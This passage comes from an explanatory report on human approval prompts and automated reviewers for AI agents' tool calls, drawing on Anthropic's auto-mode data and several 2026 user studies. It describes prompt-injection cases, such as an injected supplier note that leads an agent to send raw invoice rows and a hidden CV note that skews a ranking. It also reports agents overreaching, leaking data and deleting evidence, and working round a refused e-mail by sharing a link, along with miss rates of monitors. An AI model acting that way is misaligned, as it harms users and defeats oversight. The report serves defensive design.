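Wang and colleagues note that lasting approvals only accumulate, because products have no systematic way to reduce them. An expiry date of, say, 90 days would reduce them without anyone having to remember to do it. Approving a whole plan in advance is another way to cut prompts, but it has its own difficulties.

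### What MCP says about human approval

The current version of the MCP specification, from July 2026, recommends but does not require that there "always be a human in the loop" who can reject a tool call. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model has, indicate clearly when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned date for the next version.

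The security part of the specification also recommends that the assistant's software "prompt for user confirmation on sensitive operations" and show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks. The second recommendation is more useful to an assessor because it is easy to check. A prompt that shows only the tool's name doesn't follow it. The first doesn't define "sensitive", so an assistant can follow it and still send e-mail without asking the user.

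The Model Context Protocol doesn't mandate any particular way of interacting with users. A stop button is a poor substitute for an approval prompt. Mistral AI offers one but warns that it may come too late, and that users should consider an action done once it has reached the outside service.

### What the request should show

Dana has asked her assistant to find the delivery terms agreed with Alder Foods and send them to the buyer. A poor approval request might read: "Your assistant wants to send the delivery terms to Alder Foods. Allow?" This is accurate, but it doesn't show which buyer will get the message or which file is attached. Dana will probably press "Allow" anyway, because the request repeats what she asked for.

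A good request answers the questions on which her decision depends.

| Part of the request | What Dana sees |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Find the delivery terms we agreed with Alder Foods and send them to their buyer." |
| Account | Dana's own work mailbox |
| Recipient | Jonas Weber, j.weber@alderfoods.example, outside the company |
| Message | The full subject and text |
| Attachment | "Alder delivery terms 2026", from the Sales contracts folder, with a link to open it |
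| Effect | Alder Foods receives the message and the file |
| Can it be undone? | No, the company can't reliably recall a sent message |
| Choices | Send this message once, edit it, or reject it |

Now Dana can notice that Jonas Weber is the wrong buyer. If she corrects the address, the software has to store and run the corrected call, because her approval no longer applies to the original one.

The account matters most when an agent uses a shared login, because the message may appear to come from "Sales" instead of Dana. The software can copy the account, recipient, message and file from the stored call and its connection. The company has to supply the remaining facts, about the effect, which it can write once for each tool when it sorts its tools. Permit's card briefly describes what a tool does, but only as reading, changing or deleting data, so a payment would presumably get the same label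 as a corrected phone number.

### When harmless calls add up to a forbidden result

A complete and accurate request can still hide the problem if the problem lies in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only.
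2. A supplier's note contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that the user has forbidden sending it. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one, such as a message to a prohibited recipient, which is visible in the call itself.

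They built an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact tool, file and recipient, and then describes the history and the proposed call together in one statement. In the example, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the call would send it to the auditor. The reviewer has to decide whether that is forbidden. Links lead to the recorded events the statement is based on.

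The November 2026 study compared this screen with three others. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each screen to 20 of them. Each participant made 12 decisions, half about harmless calls and half about calls that broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved e-mail and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

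| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe calls approved | Harmless calls approved | Questions understood correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | The description and the arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The arguments, the user's restriction and every event in order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
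| Consequence-based screen | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 27 between the conventional prompt and the log, and organising the same facts around the consequence reduced them by another 10. This second comparison tests the organisation alone. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the reorganisation reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The reorganised screen may well be better than the log, but the study is too small to establish this.

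The gains in understanding are uncertain for the same reason. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the new screen than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. They found the two detailed screens about equally demanding (43.0 and 44.3 on a standard workload scale, compared with 27.3 for the conventional prompt). They also rejected slightly more harmless calls with the new screen, so part of its advantage could come from participants being more cautious in general.

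The new screen seemed to help most with long histories. In 12-step tasks, participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe calls with the new screen and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe calls with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. These subgroups are small and overlap, so the differences could be due to chance.

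The participants weren't professional reviewers, and Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Half of the calls participants saw were unsafe. Unsafe calls are much rarer in an office, which may make people less attentive. Hossain and colleagues also assumed that the statements on the consequence-based screen were correct. Reviewers might trust a wrong statement, and the researchers say that this still needs testing.

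A separate test, without participants, checked whether a software monitor could find the consequences by itself. The monitor records what the agent does and ignores the agent's account of it. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats everything the agent drew on as an ancestor of that file, even if the agent copied nothing from some of it. It then classes the proposed call as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the record has gaps. It identified 107 of 120 unsafe calls, missed seven and classed six as unknown. Of 120 harmless calls, it classed five as violations and two as unknown.

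Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block violations and unknowns without prompting anyone for approval. Unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on an agent using Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58 to 7 with Qwen3-8B. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Both models are small, and the attacks came from 24 templates, so the result may not carry over to current assistants.

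The monitor also needs a complete record, which a company won't have if its connectors log only some actions. With gaps in the record, the monitor recognised 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks because it blocked so many unknowns. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That seems sensible, because software would stop the clear cases and people would see fewer requests, each with a reason.

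The hypothetical company can adopt part of this without a monitor. It can quote the employee's original instruction on every approval request and list the files the assistant opened before making the attachment. For the auditor's report, that list would include the raw invoices, though the reviewer would still have to connect them to the report.

### Vague requests, stale calls and detours

Even a well-designed request may reach the approver without all its details. Permit's Slack notifications name the server and the tool but leave the arguments on the approval page. This keeps confidential details out of Slack, but the approver has to open the page to see them. An administrator can also select several requests on that page and approve them together, possibly without reading the arguments of each one. It would be better to require a separate decision for each payment. Approval requests can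 also be manipulated, so the company shouldn't rely on them alone to prevent a serious loss.

A call goes stale if circumstances change while it waits for approval. Permit's gateway cancels a waiting request if an administrator blocks the agent, if someone revokes the employee's permission for it, or if the assistant disconnects. Those rules cover access and connections, so they wouldn't cancel the request if Omar had paid the invoice by hand in the meantime. Only the accounting system has a record of that payment, so it should refuse the second one. Vuppala's design also repeats the checks on people. If the employee has moved to another customer account since asking, the request pauses for review even though the approver has signed off.

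The third failure comes after a rejection. Dana rejects an e-mail with a price list attached, and the assistant, still trying to complete its task, shares the list with the buyer through a link. The software allows this because Dana's rejection applied only to that one call to the e-mail tool.

The way software reports a rejection can encourage this. MCP has a type of error meant to help the model correct a call and try again, such as when a date is in the wrong format. If a person's refusal arrives in the same form without an explanation, the model may treat it as another mistake to work around. Permit's gateway includes the approver's reason, which can be a preset such as "Wrong environment" or the approver's own words. A useful reason makes clear whether the model should change the call or give up the goal. For example, "Wrong buyer, send it to Maria Keller" means the model should try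 again, while "Don't give Alder Foods this price list" rules out the link as well.

The model may still ignore the reason, so the software has to enforce the refusal. It can reject an identical call without asking again, and it can require approval for every other outward action for the rest of the task, even those that normally run without it. Work, Mistral AI's assistant, either skips a declined step or asks the user how to proceed, and asking is safer when the step was the purpose of the task. The service behind the tool should block the assistant's account from actions the company never wants, whichever route the request takes. Vuppala's design also records the refused attempt in a log that the assistant can't edit and links it to the original request.

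## How well people judge approval prompts, and what the prompts cost

The hypothetical company's approval step works only if Dana and Lena notice the calls they should reject. The approval rate, the share of prompts that people allow, is almost useless for judging how carefully they read, although it is the obvious thing to check because the assistant's software can count it automatically.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well people judge prompts. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of calls, while someone who presses "Allow" without looking approves 100%. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgment either, since someone who rejected 3% of calls at random would still allow about 97% of the harmful ones.

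A better measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful calls that people reject. A company can't calculate it from ordinary use, because nobody has a complete list of the harmful calls. Researchers therefore plant calls they know are harmful. They should also count how many harmless calls people reject, since a person who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

### Anthropic's experiment with planted commands

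Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code on a coding project that existed only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks tool calls in place of a person.

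The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Both blocked 137 commands, the reviewer alone blocked 800, the testers alone blocked 6, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

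The table also suggests that adding a person after the automated reviewer would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If testers' mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

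Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to plant the command. If it didn't, the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

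The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the project, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer rejected in the experiment, so the result shows their catch rates but not their overall accuracy.

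The experiment's main limitation for an office is that its commands were meant for programmers. Dana can judge the recipient of an e-mail much more easily than a line of code. The experiment doesn't show how large the gap between people and the reviewer would be for e-mails or customer records. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, but noted that its published data came only from Claude Code.

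Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison doesn't rely on an artificial project, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

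### What programmers do with the prompts they get

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve permission prompts by reflex.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A programmer may prefer another way of doing the job. But it shows that Claude Code's users will say no when they have an opinion about what the assistant proposes. They are unlikely to have much of an opinion about a single routine command.

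The 97% also leaves out every call that people no longer see. Many users have reduced their prompts with rules that let certain commands run without asking. Anthropic gives these figures for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because the agent can write a program that does whatever it likes. (Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.)
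- 62% had either used the mode that switches prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The interruption rate rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

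Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and the approval rate has the same weakness. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

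Watching an agent work instead of approving each action suits software development, because a programmer can usually test the code before anyone else uses it. It is much less useful for e-mail, because Dana can't stop a message that has already been sent. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its experiment supports this for long runs of routine commands, but Anthropic also sells agents that are more useful with fewer interruptions. Its objection is to approving every action, so it doesn't rule out requiring approval for particular ones, such as payments.

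### Why people stop reading

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could give more than one description of their habits.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
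|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| They focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the last one is probably too low. The participants were also volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented.

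The interviews explain some of the inattention. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly, and said there were too many to go through. Another said that someone with three hours to deliver a piece of work would read nothing and test the result afterwards. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

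Some people are less attentive because the agent works in an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. That is sensible, but it rarely applies to an office assistant that sends real e-mail and edits live customer records.

About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Both findings can hold, because a person who intends to read dangerous requests carefully must first notice that a request is dangerous.

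Other employees may not share programmers' attitudes. In the survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to e-mail or other personal information. Programmers lose little by keeping their mail from a coding agent, but the hypothetical company's assistant reads e-mail as part of its normal job, so Dana would lose much of what makes her assistant useful if she did the same.

The survey also gives administrators a reason to be careful with products that learn from past approvals. If Dana has approved 30 e-mails in a row, the software might infer that she no longer wants prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference.

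People ignored permission screens and warnings long before AI agents existed. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions that apps requested at installation, as Hossain and colleagues note. In 2018, Vance and colleagues used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to study repeated security warnings. Salerno and colleagues cite this work as evidence that repeated exposure can reduce attention. An assistant that shows the same approval box for every e-mail creates similar conditions, but the older studies don't show how quickly an office worker would stop reading it.

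### Evidence from office work

Little research has tested approval prompts in workplace assistants outside programming, partly because agents have been less common there. In the February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The studies below used simulations or small evaluations, so they don't show how employees behave after months of using an assistant at work.

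*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the closest match to the hypothetical company. The participants worked outside the software industry, and each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of e-mail, calendar, travel and banking tasks. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other 7, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

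In one group, 34 people had to approve or reject every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreach actions (40.3%). Of the necessary actions, 94.1% went ahead, so people weren't simply rejecting everything else. Their answers varied greatly with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Leaving out the phone call lowers the approval rate for overreach to 32%.

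Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant might have been glad that the assistant checked the flight without being asked. But another group's answers suggest that preferences don't explain every approval. These participants first said how they wanted an assistant to handle various actions, and then set rules for when it should ask. In 56 cases, the assistant later sought approval for an overreach action that the participant had earlier said an assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of the 56.

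In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice that an attacker has manipulated their assistant. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine tasks. In one, they chose a job candidate while a hidden note in a CV distorted the assistant's ranking. In another, they answered e-mails with an assistant that leaked information and deleted the evidence.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". A reminder beside every response raised this to 20%, and an alert that stopped the work raised it to 25%. The differences between the warnings need some caution because Li and colleagues report the group sizes inconsistently, as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The study also measured what people noticed, not what they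 approved. But someone who hasn't noticed the hidden note has little reason to reject the interview invitation that follows from it.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from an evaluation in which 16 people used a spreadsheet assistant that divided its work into steps they could inspect and change. They found errors that, according to the researchers, they would have missed by checking only the finished sheet. Instead of answering a series of yes-or-no prompts, they took part in decisions about the work, much as a programmer does when reviewing a plan.

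The office-style tests of approval had better catch rates than Anthropic's experiment, but they also made the task easier.

| Study | Tasks | How common bad calls were | Bad calls approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding | One planted command per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | E-mail, documents, purchasing | 6 of 12 decisions | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | E-mail, calendar, travel, banking | 7 of 18 actions | 40.3% |

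In the second and third studies, bad calls were frequent and the participants' only task was to supervise the assistant. Dana sees few bad calls and answers prompts while doing other work, so her catch rate may well be lower than these studies suggest. However, she knows her customers, unlike the participants in the simulations.

### Time, interruptions and waiting

Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time was 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the consequence-based screen. If each of the hypothetical company's 400 employees answered 20 prompts a day, they would together spend nearly 18 hours a day on them at eight seconds per prompt. At 33 seconds, the total would be about 73 hours a day, so an approval screen that people need to study is practical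 only if they don't see it often.

These figures cover only the time to decide, not the time Dana needs to find her place again in the document she was writing when the prompt appeared. The time she loses this way depends on when prompts arrive, so five prompts together may disturb her less than five spread over an hour.

The assistant also has to wait for approval. If Dana starts a long task and goes to a meeting, she may return to find that it stopped at the first e-mail. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Less waiting could explain part of the difference, but the teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive.

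### Workarounds and misplaced confidence

People who find prompts too burdensome may switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let all actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear, for example because it named a program without showing what the program would do. Some reports belong to both groups. Since these are all reports of problems, they don't show how often switching prompts off leads to damage.

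A company can stop employees from turning off approval prompts in its office assistant, but if the number of prompts stays the same, employees may click "Allow" without reading them. That could be harder to manage than disabled prompts, because an administrator can find those in the settings but can't tell from the log whether an approval was careless.

Prompts can also make people feel safer than they are. In Yan's study, the group that set its own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, but both groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. Before the tasks in Li and colleagues' study, 75.3% of participants were confident they could spot problems with AI.

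Some checking doesn't necessarily correct this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people supervising coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. How often they found faults varied considerably between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same.

Hossain and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure how well reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Reviewers scored 0.210 with the conventional prompt, only slightly better than 0.25, and 0.143 with the consequence-based screen.

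The company can make the same mistake as its employees. If its log records that Dana approved an e-mail, an auditor may assume that she checked the recipient, although the log shows only that she clicked "Allow".

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A rough calculation can help a company decide which tools should require a prompt. If a share *p* of calls is harmful and people catch a share *c* of those, the company needs on average 1 / (*p* × *c*) prompts to stop one harmful call. The table assumes that one call in 1,000 is harmful and that each prompt takes eight seconds.

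| Catch rate | Prompts for each harmful call stopped | Time spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | 20,000 | 44 hours |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | About 7,400 | 16 hours |
| 60% (Yan's participants who approved every action) | About 1,700 | 4 hours |

It is worth spending 16 hours to stop a €42,000 payment to a fraudster, but not to stop one wrong phone number in a customer record, which someone can correct in a minute. Lena probably also catches a larger share of bad requests than Dana does, since she can compare each payment with its invoice and sees far fewer requests.

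The company won't know its own values of *p* and *c* at first, and the time per prompt leaves out interruptions and waiting, but the formula is still useful for comparing tools. If the company stops asking about calls that are almost certainly harmless, and this makes harmful calls twice as common among the remaining prompts, each harmful call that people stop needs half as much attention, even if nobody reads more carefully.

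## Reducing the number of prompts

Suppose that each of the hypothetical company's 400 employees gets 15 prompts a day and spends eight seconds on each. Together they spend about 13.3 hours a day answering 6,000 prompts. If one call in 2,000 is harmful, three harmful calls a day come up for approval. If employees catch 13.6% of them, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they stop about 0.4 a day. Over a working week, they spend about 67 hours on prompts and stop about two harmful calls.

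All of these figures except the 13.6% are assumptions, and so is the split below. A real company could count its prompts in the assistant's log but would have to guess how many calls were harmful.

| Call | Prompts a day | Harmful calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail to colleagues | 2,400 | 0.2 |
| E-mail to outsiders | 1,500 | 1.6 |
| Customer record updates | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Payments | 100 | 0.2 |
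| Total | 6,000 | 3.0 |

### Removing tools and allowing narrow calls

Removing unused tools saves little time, because a tool that the assistant never calls causes no prompts. Removing tools does prevent prompts for unwanted calls, such as replies proposed by an agent meant only to summarise mail, but an employee who needs a removed tool twice a year has to request it.

A narrow allow rule that lets the assistant e-mail colleagues without asking would save much more. Most products set one mode for a whole tool, so the simplest way is to offer both a "send internal e-mail" tool, which refuses outside addresses and is set to allow, and the ordinary "send e-mail" tool, which stays on ask. Staff would then spend a total of eight hours a day answering 3,600 prompts. The 0.2 harmful internal messages a day would go out unreviewed, but at a catch rate of 13.6%, employees were stopping only one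 about every 37 working days.

Internal messages can still do damage. Shane Mac's agent sent his bank balance to colleagues, and a message to all 400 employees is hard to take back. The internal tool should therefore block attachments and mailing lists, although these limits would make the reduction in prompts somewhat smaller.

Allow rules also tend to become too broad. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code users who had written their own rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of those rules let the agent run almost anything. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the rules it identifies as too broad and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that its list of dangerous rules can't be complete. An administrator can test a proposed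 rule by writing down the worst call it would permit.

### Approving a plan or a batch

A plan replaces the prompts for several steps with one decision at the start. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent reads files and explores the project but normally can't edit anything until the user has approved its written plan. The user can edit the plan, send it back, or approve it and choose how closely to supervise the work that follows. If the approval prompt is open, the keyboard shortcut for switching modes also approves the plan, so a user could approve it by accident.

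Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single prompts, but a plan often leaves out details the user needs to check. "Send the delivery terms to Alder Foods' buyer" doesn't show which buyer the assistant has picked. The assistant may also read an injected instruction after Dana has approved the plan. An office product should list the recipients and files in the plan, and ask again before any call that the plan doesn't contain. Claude Code instead switches the session to the mode the user picked, which determines how much checking follows.

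Grouping puts similar calls in one prompt while still showing the exact arguments of each. If Dana asks the assistant to correct ten delivery addresses, one prompt can list each customer with the old and new address, and let her remove a line. If all 2,000 record updates come in batches of ten and each batch takes 40 seconds to check, they cause 200 prompts. The company's total then falls to 1,800 prompts a day, and the time spent checking them falls from 8 hours to 5.8. The time falls by a smaller proportion than the number of prompts because someone still has to read the addresses.

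Listing several tool calls in one approval prompt can make an odd entry easier to spot, but it can also encourage people to approve ten changes after checking two. Grouping calls this way suits those that differ in only one or two values and that someone can correct later.

### Making mistakes reversible

The company may not need prompts for changes that staff can undo. The customer database keeps old values, so the assistant could update records without prompts and send each account's salesperson a daily list of changes. That would remove the remaining 200 prompts for record updates, but someone would have to read the lists, and a shipment might leave for the wrong address before anyone read them. For e-mail, the company could delay each message by ten minutes so the sender can withdraw it, but this only helps if the sender notices the mistake in that time.

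Claude Cowork keeps a prompt for actions that can't be undone. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the assistant needs the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a research prototype for coding agents that runs a command in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the working environment), reports what changed, and rolls the changes back if the approver refuses. In one case, a database update the user had requested also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was reason enough to refuse. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the update the user needed.

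The prototype used a model as the approver. Its median decision took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. The average cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. The method requires trying the action first, so it could work for a customer database with a test copy but not for sending an e-mail.

### Confining work to an isolated environment

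Running commands in an isolated environment, or sandbox, can also reduce prompts by limiting what the commands can reach. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cuts permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But sandboxes need maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and make an opening in the isolation for any task that needs the network or the user's own computer.

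Isolation would remove almost none of the hypothetical company's 6,000 prompts, because sending e-mail, updating customer records and paying suppliers happen in live systems outside the sandbox. Cowork already runs the assistant's code in isolation on Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't change what Claude can do through the access a user has granted. Isolation is more useful for work on copies, such as analysing a spreadsheet or converting a folder of documents.

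### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code, began in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It works in this order:

1. Some calls, such as reading a file, run without review. The rest go to the reviewer.
2. The reviewer makes a fast first check and answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
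3. If the first check flags the call, the reviewer examines the same material again, this time reasoning through it before deciding. This second check is slower and costs more, but most calls never need it.
4. If the reviewer still objects, the software blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. The agent is supposed to look for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and returns to human approval. If the agent is running without a user, the software ends the run.

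The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent therefore can't justify a bad call to the reviewer, and text injected into a web page doesn't reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also lacks some context. If Dana never mentioned Jonas Weber, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found his address in a contract or made it up.

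A separate check scans incoming content for injected instructions and warns the agent about them. In the current version of Claude Code, a call also fails if the review produces no verdict, for example because the server timed out.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic first tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real calls where the agent had overreached. The 52 calls came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

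| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overreaching calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most false alarms, but it also clears some overreaching calls that the first flagged. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would interrupt long tasks.

The 0.4% is fairly precise. It corresponds to about 40 calls out of 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate for overreaching calls is less certain, because it corresponds to about nine calls out of 52, with an interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic could collect only the overreaching calls that someone had noticed, and those that nobody noticed may be harder for the reviewer to catch too.

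### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, published a much worse result in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems (DevOps): deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. In one, the agent had to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a system where other people had jobs with similar names.

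The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%, 95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%). The reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it examined. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

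Ji and colleagues write that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests sampled different things. Later tests that Anthropic ran or paid for differed from both in what they sampled.

| Test | Harmful calls it sampled | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 overreaching calls that people had noticed in real work | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
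| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 unauthorised actions, with permitted and forbidden targets that closely resembled each other | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted among prompts | 11% |
| Apollo Research with Anthropic, August | Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions, after improvements | 7% |

The reviewer did well when the command was plainly dangerous and badly when the danger was in choosing the wrong target among several similar ones. The overall miss rate depends on how many calls of each kind a company has, so none of these figures can be used as a general miss rate.

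The independent test was limited to one agent model, simulated systems and a single run of each request. A second model, Claude Opus, labelled which actions were authorised, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April. In its work with Apollo Research, a safety company, it gave the reviewer more information about the environment. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

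An office assistant will face both kinds of danger. An order to forward the whole customer list to a stranger resembles the planted commands, but a request to "send them to their buyer", when Alder Foods has two buyers, is much closer to the requests that Ji and colleagues wrote.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favours the reviewer. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of these sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. The grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and again for how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm that scored at least 7 for severity counted as serious, and auto mode also did better at the other severity levels.

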